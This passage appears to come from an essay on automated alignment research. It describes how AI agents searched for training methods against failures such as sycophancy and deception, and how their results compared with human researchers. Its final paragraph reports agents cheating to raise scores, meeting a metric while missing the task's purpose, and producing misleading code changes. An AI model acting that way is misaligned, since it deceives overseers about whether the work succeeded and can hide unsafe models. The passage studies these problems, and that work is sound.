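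Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 covers three quarters of the distance to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of their benchmark scores, so a method that scored 0.75 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third scored 0 overall, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

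The agents' best methods improved results on all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they also worked on larger models. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison was uneven because people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did only about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

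So people added little to the search for a training method. But they had already decided that sycophancy is a failure, chosen or built the benchmarks, and ruled out methods that copied a stronger model. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised only one of them found methods that didn't generalise. TASTE requires judgement earlier, before anyone has defined success.

People who set a target for an agent can't always tell whether the agent has met it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Agents sometimes cheated to raise a score, and often improved a measure while missing the purpose of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, which often misled the researchers who read them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues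 that errors of this kind could lead a developer to believe that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive them.
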